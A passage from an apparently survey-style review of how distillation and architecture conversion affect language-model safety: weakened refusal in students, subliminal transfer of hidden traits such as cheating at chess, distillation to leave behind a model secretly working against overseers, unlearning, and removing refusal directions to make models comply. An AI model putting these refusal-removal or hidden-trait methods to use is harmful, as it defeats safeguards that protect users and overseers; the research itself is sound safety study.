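| | Task score | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | Task score | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

A developer who looked only at task scores would choose the chat template every time, and Gemma would then fulfil about half of the unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench. The task scores are also a weak measure of capability, because a student that learns the style of Dolly's answers will produce text that overlaps with them more, even if it is no better at the tasks.

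Llama's 29.8% on HarmBench after training in plain text looks like an oddity of one run. The rate was 12.6% with reverse KL divergence instead of forward, and 12.5% with a mixture of the two, almost the same as before distillation. The chat template had a more stable effect. With reverse KL divergence, it still raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 41.3% and Llama's HarmBench rate to 26.6%.

Training in plain text protects refusal less than it appears to in the table. Budathoki and colleagues also ran SORRY-Bench in plain text, where the students distilled in that format had become much less safe. Gemma's rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0%, Llama's from 35.2% to 50.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Much of the damage on this test was in the format used for training, so a test with the chat template would miss it. This matters most for open models, because anyone who runs one can leave out the template's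 markers.

Medical models show a similar loss. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) found that a general model trained on a medical model's harmless answers became less safe than the medical model and less safe than it had been before the training.

### Training on the reasons for refusing

Students might keep their refusals better if they also learned the reasons for them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment is an attempt to teach those reasons. A reasoning model receives a prompt and a written safety policy, works through what the policy requires, and answers. The developer removes the policy, discards any unsafe answers, and trains the student on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. The student never sees the policy's text, so it has to learn the content.

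Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the method with seven teachers and six students. Six of the teachers were DeepSeek's distillations of R1, and the seventh was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. The students were Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. Pathmanathan and Huang mixed harmful and harmless prompts, and again trained only adapters.

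For three of the teachers, the table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful prompts disguised in various ways. The paper has no figure for Gemma before training.

| Student | Before | Teacher: R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Teacher: R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Teacher: QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1% | 11.6% | 13.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1% | 26.5% | 18.8% | 67.3% |
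| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7% | 11.0% | 47.3% | 20.4% |

Across the five students and seven teachers, attack success fell in 22 of the 35 pairs and rose in 13. On two other sets of harmful prompts, it fell in 27 and 29 pairs. These results are much better than those of the other two experiments, but they varied widely between pairs. Llama-3.2-1B, the safest student on WildJailbreak before distillation, became less safe on it with six of the seven teachers. QwQ-32B made most of the Qwen students less safe, although larger teachers had generally given safer answers on the training prompts.

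Pathmanathan and Huang used the same Llama Guard model to filter the training data and to grade the results. This weakens the experiment, because a kind of unsafe answer that the model tends to miss could both stay in the training data and be graded as safe in the results.

They also give no task scores from before training, so readers cannot compare the change in safety with the change in capability. The scores after training suggest that some students lost much of their capability. Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.1% on GSM8K and 75.3% on part of the MMLU exam after learning from the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, but only 44.2% and 27.4% after learning from the smallest one. The last figure is barely better than guessing, and a student this weak may fail to help an attacker because it lacks the ability rather than because it refuses.

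The R1 distillations served only as teachers here, but their starting models affect how refusal can be studied in them. According to the paper's list of starting models, DeepSeek built five of the six on models with no instruction training, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and only the largest on a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first five therefore had little or no refusal behaviour to lose. A researcher could compare them with R1 to see how much refusal they acquired, but testing a student before and after distillation makes sense only for the largest.

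### Choosing among several answers

Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that a student model's answers to the same harmful prompt were often inconsistent. They sampled eight answers to each prompt. In many cases where the first answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the student had learned to refuse but did not do so reliably.

They then looked for a way to recognise the unsafe answers without a judge. For each answer, they ran the distilled student and its original version on the same text and compared the activations at the last token:

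$$s = \frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}\rVert} .$$

Here $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the activations of the two versions at the same layer, and $s$ is their cosine similarity. Unsafe answers tended to have a higher $s$, so the distilled student was processing them much as the original would have. The remedy is to generate eight answers and return the one with the lowest $s$.

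With layer 12 used in every model, this method reduced attack success on the three safety tests by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% of its previous value. Picking one of the eight answers at random made almost no difference. The students also lost an average of 8% of their GSM8K score and 11% of their MMLU score, because the answer least like the original model's is not always the best one. The loss can vary widely between tests. When Qwen2.5-14B had the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation as its teacher, its attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 15.4% to 5.7%. Its GSM8K score fell only from 84.3% to 82.2%, but its MMLU score fell from 59.8% to 43.4%.

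Pathmanathan and Huang got reductions of 42% to 56% when they picked the best layer for each model and each test. They treat these as an upper limit, since an operator would not know in advance which layer to use. The method also worked after a further stage of reinforcement learning, with reductions of 22% to 48% at layer 12.

An operator has to generate eight answers, keep the original student and run both versions on every answer. A rule that favours the least familiar answer might well also select a refusal when a harmless request sounds harmful. GSM8K and MMLU contain no such requests, so they can't measure this over-refusal.

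### Why refusal weakens

The three experiments suggest different reasons for the loss. The training data may have contained no refusals for the student to learn from. Training may have overwritten refusals that the student had already learned. Or the student may have learned the teacher's behavior but sometimes reverted to its own earlier behavior.

A lack of refusals in the training data could explain what Budathoki and colleagues found, since they used harmless data. Nothing in such training penalises a failure to refuse, as in the earlier example of a student that agreed with its teacher on 99.6% of prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation. The students of Zhang and colleagues trained mostly on refusals and other cautious replies, and two of them still became significantly more vulnerable. It also doesn't explain the effect of the chat template, since the plain-text and chat versions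 of Dolly contained equally few refusals. Missing refusals are more likely to be decisive for a student with no safety training, such as a new state-space model that starts from random weights, because it would have to learn every refusal from its teacher.

Overwriting explains the template results better. If a student's refusals depend on the chat markers, training it to comply with thousands of requests that carry those markers should weaken its refusals. The damage should also grow with the share of the data that uses the markers, and for Gemma it did. Its SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.2% with no examples in the chat template to 38.9% with half, 44.4% with four fifths and 51.4% with all.

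Budathoki and colleagues also looked for overwriting inside the students. They computed each student's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before and after distillation. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 after training in plain text, but 0.75 for Llama, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.53 for Gemma after training with the chat template. The lower similarities support overwriting, but the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the training dataset, so part of the shift may reflect a change in how the students process familiar instructions, unrelated to harm.

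A small experiment on 40 harmful prompts suggests that some of the old refusal behaviour remained. Removing the refusal direction from the activations of the chat-trained students raised attack success from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen, so these students were evidently still using the direction to refuse. The same intervention lowered Llama's rate, but only because many of its answers became repetitive or went off topic.

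Zhang and colleagues consider catastrophic forgetting the most important cause of the loss in their students, citing lower maths scores as evidence. Their own data make this doubtful, at least if forgetting means a general loss of earlier abilities. Llama scored about the same on GSM8K after training on all the replies (62.6%) as after training on simple refusals (61.5%), but its attack success rate was 13.9% in the first case and 5.9% in the second. The content of the replies evidently affected refusal more than maths.

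The evidence that students keep their earlier unsafe behavior comes from Pathmanathan and Huang, whose student models processed unsafe answers much as they had before distillation. Their "base model" is the student before distillation, which in their experiment was a chat model with some safety training and weaknesses of its own. Keeping earlier behavior can explain why some unsafe answers remain after training that mostly works, but not why a student becomes less safe than it was before. Llama-3.2-1B did become less safe with its largest teacher, going from 18.7% to 47.3% on WildJailbreak, so something in the training must have caused the change.

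Pathmanathan and Huang partly tested whether the extra unsafe answers come from the pretrained model that existed before any safety training. They applied their selection method to ordinary chat models, with the pretrained versions as the originals, and attack success hardly changed. This counts against that explanation for chat models that haven't been distilled, though a distilled student might be different.

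Behavior left over from earlier training could therefore explain why a student still fails to refuse some requests after being trained to refuse, and overwriting could explain why it loses refusals it already had. Neither explanation requires the teacher and student to have different architectures.

### The same loss without a teacher

Overwriting doesn't require a teacher either. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and training a student on harmless data is a form of fine-tuning. For comparison, Budathoki and colleagues trained the same students on the same Dolly data with the chat template, using only the reference answers. The table gives attack success rates.

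| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

The teacher did not cause Gemma's large loss on SORRY-Bench or Qwen's losses on both tests. In the other three rows, distillation more than doubled the rise that fine-tuning caused. So a teacher sometimes adds to the loss, but a researcher who reported only the last column would blame distillation for damage that mostly comes from fine-tuning.

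The extra damage may have come from teachers that had lost refusals themselves. The paper's table of task scores lists the teachers as fine-tuned. If that fine-tuning used Dolly and the chat template, it would have made them less safe, because in a separate run the same treatment raised Gemma-2-9B's SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. Another possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues cite from the anonymous paper *To Distill or Not to Distill*, is that matching a teacher's probabilities harms safety about 50% more than training on its text. That agrees with the results for Llama but not for Qwen.

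A teacher can also limit the damage. Training Gemma only on Dolly's answers in the chat template had raised its SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%. Budathoki and colleagues then made this training half of the training loss and used the probabilities of a teacher given plain text for the other half. The rate was 18.3%. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the weakened refusal, but among the runs with a teacher, Gemma's rate rose steeply only when both models used the chat template. The teacher's plain-text probabilities apparently kept Gemma close to its earlier behaviour, though the reason is unclear from the experiment.

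The o1-mini experiment has no equivalent control. Training on a teacher's written replies is itself ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether it did harm because the replies came from a different model. Training each student on its own refusals to the same prompts would help clarify this.

### Refusal after conversion

No published study appears to have measured refusal before and after converting a transformer into a state-space or hybrid model. The conversion studies described earlier mostly measured task performance, and the state-space and hybrid models that Bosco and Srinivasan tested had no original transformer to compare with.

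Suitable models already exist. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues converted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refuses many harmful requests and which Zhang and colleagues later used as a student. However, the evidence from Dolly suggests that the instruction and preference training at the end of Wang and Paliotta's recipe could weaken refusal even if the new layers reproduced attention perfectly.

To tell whether the new architecture weakened refusal, a tester would need more than measurements from before and after the conversion. The tester would also have to retrain the original transformer in the same way, with its attention layers left in place. If attack success were 10% for the original, 25% for the retrained transformer and 30% for the converted model, retraining would account for 15 points of the 20-point increase, and the new layers for no more than 5.

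## Whether hidden tendencies pass between different architectures

A student model can acquire a tendency from its teacher even when the training text seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. An operator who replaces a model by distillation could therefore copy a hidden fault along with the skills, and reading the training data wouldn't reveal it. In most demonstrations, however, the teacher and student began as the same pretrained model.

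### The original experiments

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls." They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. Afterwards, the student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

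Cloud and colleagues got the same effect with code and written reasoning in place of numbers. They also reproduced it in a small image network, as Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Through Noise*. The network had extra outputs that were not used in recognising handwritten digits, its main task. They trained a teacher on digits, then took a student that started from the same random weights and trained it to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits without being trained on any images of them.

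Hidden tendencies mostly did not pass between different base models. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Even when the teacher and student share a base model, transfer depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained the smallest possible adapter, and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights also transferred the preference when they used far more data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt in testing differs from the one in fine-tuning. A tester who changes the system prompt could therefore miss an acquired tendency.

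Dubiński and colleagues transferred traits more worrying than a preference for owls between copies of the same model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students answered such questions in French 23.5% of the time, and never when the name was male. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

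### Why shared starting weights help

Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait when its weights move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of a model's logits on the unrelated training prompts. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of how much each logit changes per unit of change in each weight, measured at $\theta_0$. The teacher's logits are then approximately

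$$f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon d) \approx f(\theta_0) + \varepsilon J d .$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to match these logits. With half the squared error as its loss, the gradient at the start is $-\varepsilon J^\top J d$, so one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^\top J d .$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's direction is

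$$d^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. It moves the student towards that direction unless the trait has no effect on the logits for these prompts ($Jd = 0$). Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind.

A student can move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring the trait. Let $g$ measure the trait, for example the logit for "owl" after a question about favourite animals. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single training step that raised $g$, then $d$ is the gradient of $g$, and the student's $g$ rises by $\eta\varepsilon\lVert Jd\rVert^2$. If the teacher was trained differently, $d$ may point in another direction, and the student's $g$ need not rise. The derivation also covers only a small step.

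Now let the student start from different weights, where its Jacobian is $K$. Much of its first step will reflect ordinary differences between the two models. To isolate the trait, compare this student with a control that learns from the teacher's original version, which lacks the trait. The two students' first steps differ by $\eta\varepsilon K^\top J d$, and the inner product of this difference with $d$ is

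$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,(Kd)^\top (Jd),$$

which can be positive or negative. Take a model with two weights and one logit, with $J = (1, 2)$ and $d = (1, 0)^\top$. Then $Jd = 1$, and a student that shares the teacher's start moves along $(1, 2)$, which has an inner product of 1 with $d$. If instead $K = (-1, 2)$, the student moves along $(-1, 2)$, and the inner product is −1. The same training data now pushes the student away from the teacher's direction.

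If the architectures differ, $d$ isn't a direction in the student's weights, but the trait can still be measured in the student. If $k$ is the gradient of the student's own $g$, training on the biased teacher's outputs changes $g$ by $\eta\varepsilon\,(Kk)^\top(Jd)$ relative to the control. This change is positive when strengthening the trait would shift the student's logits on the unrelated prompts in roughly the same way as it shifted the teacher's. Transfer is therefore possible, but not guaranteed, when the starting weights differ.

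### Whether two models share the connection

A model told to love cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, an association that another model trained on similar text could also have learned. Or the connection could be an accident of one model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and using the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should drown out learned associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

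They conclude that a student needs the same starting weights as its teacher to pick up a trait, because otherwise it will not share the teacher's accidental connections. The experiment is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait. But the teacher and student were the same model in every pair, so the claim about different models is an inference. Learned associations could still carry a weaker signal between different models.

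Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reach a similar view in a different way. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats." acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. This also helps connect the derivation to prompted teachers. Prompting does not change a teacher's weights, but adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a bias, which is a kind of weight.

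They then took steering vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. A model's own vector made it better at predicting number sequences it had written under the same trait. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. This suggests that the numbers carry a signal specific to the model that wrote them, although the test measured prediction and did not train a student on another model's numbers.

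### Experiments with different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer does not require the same starting weights, pretraining data or architecture. The table compares these results with others from different base models.

| Source | Teacher and student | What the student learned from | Result | Control | Result with the same base model |
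|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | Answers to ordinary instructions | 9.5% of letter counts correct | 9.3% | 44.1% to 59.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B | One million number sequences | "Cat" in a few percent of answers | 0% (before training) | 57% to 80% |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, both directions | Number sequences | 14% of runs beat every control | Students of neutral teachers | 97% of runs (Pythia), 86% (OLMo) |
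| Tang and colleagues | 30 pairs of different models | Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | Transfer in 26 pairs | Students of neutral teachers | No consistent advantage in the main tests |

In the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, then trained students on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they trained adapters only on the attention layers of both models. A Nemotron student gained nothing from Qwen's answers, although it evidently could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly.

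Tang and colleagues asked whether any transfer occurs, which is much easier to show. They trained thousands of students with different training settings and counted how many gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs passed this test. By chance, more than 229 would pass only 5% of the time. In the runs that passed, the median gain in the animal's probability was 2.5 percentage points and the largest was 18.9. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, these figures were 35.3 and 98.9.

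These results conflict less than they seem to. If only one run in seven shows an effect between different models, and the effect is usually small, an experiment with a single pair of models and one set of training settings will probably find nothing. Feng and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their Llama student acquired a slight preference from the same numbers that gave the Qwen student a strong one. But they compared the Llama student with Llama before fine-tuning, not with a Llama trained on neutral numbers from Qwen, so ordinary fine-tuning could explain some of the change.

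The traits also differ in kind. Giving a model a favourite animal may take only a slight change if it already knows about animals, whereas counting letters accurately is a skill. Tang and colleagues mostly used small base models, and with Pythia, their strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Simple number frequencies may explain some of the transfer in small models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used. Training on these numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% within OLMo. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. Frequencies are a cruder signal than patterns within a sequence, so they might transfer more easily to a different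 model, though Tang and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student in this experiment.

The transfer in 26 of 30 pairs came from on-policy distillation, in which the student received the teacher's probabilities for every token the two vocabularies shared. The text never mentioned the chosen animal, the bear, but the probabilities included those for "bear", and the teacher ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Engineers who distil from probabilities should therefore expect more to transfer than those who train on written answers.

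Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. With on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. The failed transfer from Qwen to Nemotron is therefore weak evidence about other pairs, or even about transfer from Nemotron to Qwen.

A trait can pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, but it may be partly visible in the text. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, whose teacher had a system prompt favouring Catholicism, and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A newer judge model rejected about half of a sample of the answers containing such words, compared with 2% of the other answers. After they rebuilt the dataset with this judge as the filter, students with the smallest adapter named Catholicism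 about half as often as before.

### How much the change of architecture matters

Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, so transfer between them does not show what happens when attention is replaced by a recurrent layer. Nemotron-3-Nano combines attention with Mamba layers, but it also differs from the Qwen teacher in its starting weights and pretraining data, so its failure to learn can't be attributed to its architecture.

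Brockers and colleagues ran a more controlled test of changing the architecture, though only in the small digit network. They gave the student the teacher's output layers and started the rest from new random weights. The student still learned from noise to recognise digits when it had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when they replaced the fully connected network with a convolutional one. But when the layer that classifies the digits also started from new random weights, the student's accuracy stayed at chance. Compatible output layers therefore mattered more than the design of the hidden layers.

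A converted language model normally keeps its teacher's output layer and most of its teacher's feed-forward weights, so it starts much closer to its teacher than Llama is to Qwen. Hidden tendencies should therefore pass to it more easily than to an unrelated model, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Transfer of weakened refusal

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from their activations. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts at several strengths of this intervention. They then trained students that began as copies of the unmodified teacher on these answers, and trained a control student on the unmodified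 teacher's answers to the same prompts.

The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench test.

| Strength of intervention | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

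König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the student's rise in attack success over the control student, divided by the teacher's rise:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{normal}}} .$$

At the greatest strength, the ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$ for Qwen and $(33-2)/(97-1) = 0.32$ for Llama. The Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's outputs were degenerate at this strength. Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen's became less safe as soon as their teacher had lost a substantial share of them.

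The control students show that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers did not cause the rise. But the researchers filtered the answers only for repetition and failed generation, so a weakened teacher's answers may have differed visibly, perhaps by containing fewer warnings. They also did not steer a teacher along a random direction of the same size, which would have shown whether any strong disturbance has this effect. Since each student shared its teacher's starting weights, the ratios are weak evidence about students with a new architecture.

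### Using distillation to leave tendencies behind

If hidden tendencies pass poorly between different networks, a developer could use distillation to remove them. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes this approach. Suppose a powerful model has learned to cheat on its training tasks, and the developer worries that it is also secretly working against its overseers. The developer trains a weaker model, which is unlikely to have this problem, to imitate the powerful one.

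Distillation gives the developer control over the data. The original training may have needed tasks on which cheating was common, but the trained model can demonstrate its skills on almost any set of tasks. The developer can therefore choose tasks on which it behaves well and filter out the remaining bad examples. Distillation also costs far less than the original reinforcement learning, so the developer can try several times.

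The essay, from an AI safety research organisation, reports no experiments. It lists several ways the plan could fail. Some harmful examples may be too subtle to filter out, especially if the powerful model planted them. The student may infer enough from harmless examples to develop the same internal structure as its teacher. Or training any sufficiently capable model may tend to produce the same problem.

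Subliminal learning makes the second of these failures more plausible, particularly when the developer distils the powerful model back into its own base model, which is one of the essay's main cases. The teacher and student then share their starting weights, which is when transfer has been strongest. A student with a different architecture and its own pretraining might be safer, but would probably cost more to train.

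There is better evidence that distillation can leave capabilities behind. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous capability by further training, called unlearning, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained it to suppress its Korean, then distilled it into a new network with the same architecture and random weights. The student kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Experiments on removing multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic gave similar results.

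One control experiment shows that the starting weights made the difference. The researchers trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match a model that had never learned Korean. Both came to match its outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned both on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held the capability even though its outputs no longer showed it.

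Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights partially before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ the extent of the damage. A larger $\alpha$ made the capability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

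The method again slowed relearning in a more realistic test, which removed knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. But it also lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

These experiments replaced the weights and kept the architecture, but a student with a new architecture and random weights should also fail to inherit suppressed capabilities, for the same reason. A converted model would probably keep them, because it keeps many of the old weights. Distillation into random weights can also remove refusals as easily as it removes Korean, if the training data elicits neither.

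## Where refusal sits inside different architectures

When a replacement model stops refusing, it may have lost the ability to recognise a harmful request, or it may still recognise one and answer anyway. Its answers look the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell the two cases apart by examining the model's activations, using methods developed mainly on transformers.

### The refusal direction and the linear probe

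If $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts at one layer, the refusal direction is

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} .$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the activations controlled refusal in the chat models they tested. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

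A linear probe uses the same activations to classify prompts. From an activation vector $h$, it estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to separate the two sets of prompts. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's weights can point in a different direction from $r$. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the weights detected harm well but did not control refusal when amplified, so they used the probe only as a detector.

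Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past its safeguards) makes it comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of the 11 led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which helps explain why one average direction works as well as it does.

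### Aligning the activations of two models

A researcher can't simply copy a refusal direction from one model to another, because the coordinates of each model's activations take on different meanings during training. Before aligning the two models' activation spaces, Bosco and Srinivasan found a cosine similarity of only 0.01 between the source model's refusal direction and the target's.

To align two models, the researcher runs both on the same prompts and puts their activations into matrices $X_s$ (source) and $X_t$ (target), with one column per prompt. A free linear map minimises

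$$\lVert W X_s - X_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 ,$$

where $W$ can be any matrix and $\lambda$ discourages large entries. A rotation $R$ minimises $\lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$ under the condition $R^\top R = I$, which preserves all lengths and angles. (Strictly, this condition also allows reflections.)

A free map can make two models look more alike than they are, because it can stretch the space. Suppose the first coordinate represents refusal in both models, and the map stretches it by a factor of 10. The source direction $(0.1, 0.995)$ is nearly unrelated to refusal, with a cosine of 0.1 to the refusal direction. The map turns it into $(1, 0.995)$, which raises the cosine to 0.71. A rotation would have left it at 0.1. In practice, the free map gave random source directions a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

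The rotation is a stricter test, but a good fit does not prove shared structure, because a rotation can always be found that carries one given direction exactly onto another. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts together, so it could have matched the contrast between the two sets and little else. Their results on kinds of harm left out of the fitting are more informative.

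### Refusal outside transformers

Bosco and Srinivasan used two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as their main source models. Their targets were Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model; RWKV-6, a recurrent network; and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with attention at only 13 of its 81 layers. They repeated part of the work on a second state-space model, Falcon3-Mamba-7B.

They first tested whether probes on Falcon-Mamba's internals could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones matched in length and wording. A probe given only surface features of the prompts scored 0.54. A probe on the output of the Mamba layer scored 0.99, and one on the step size, which sets how strongly each token updates the state, scored 0.95. But the step size doesn't seem to control refusal, because the model refused about as often when they replaced it with a constant.

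They then trained a probe on Llama and used a rotation to transfer it to the other three models, where it scored 1.00 in each. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the scores were 0.33 in Falcon-Mamba, 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2. Because perfect scores can't distinguish a good match from an adequate one, they also fitted everything on seven of the eight prompt categories and tested on the eighth, leaving out each category in turn. In the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe fell to 0.78 and the transferred probe to 0.75. The two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the categories, so the same categories were difficult for both. This is good evidence that the models share more than a single contrast between harmful and harmless text.

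To test whether the shared refusal direction affects behaviour, they suppressed the carried-over direction in each target model and measured attack success on harmful prompts. As a control, they used the same rotation to carry over a random direction, then removed its component along the target's own refusal direction.

| Target | Source | Unchanged | Carried-over direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
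|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
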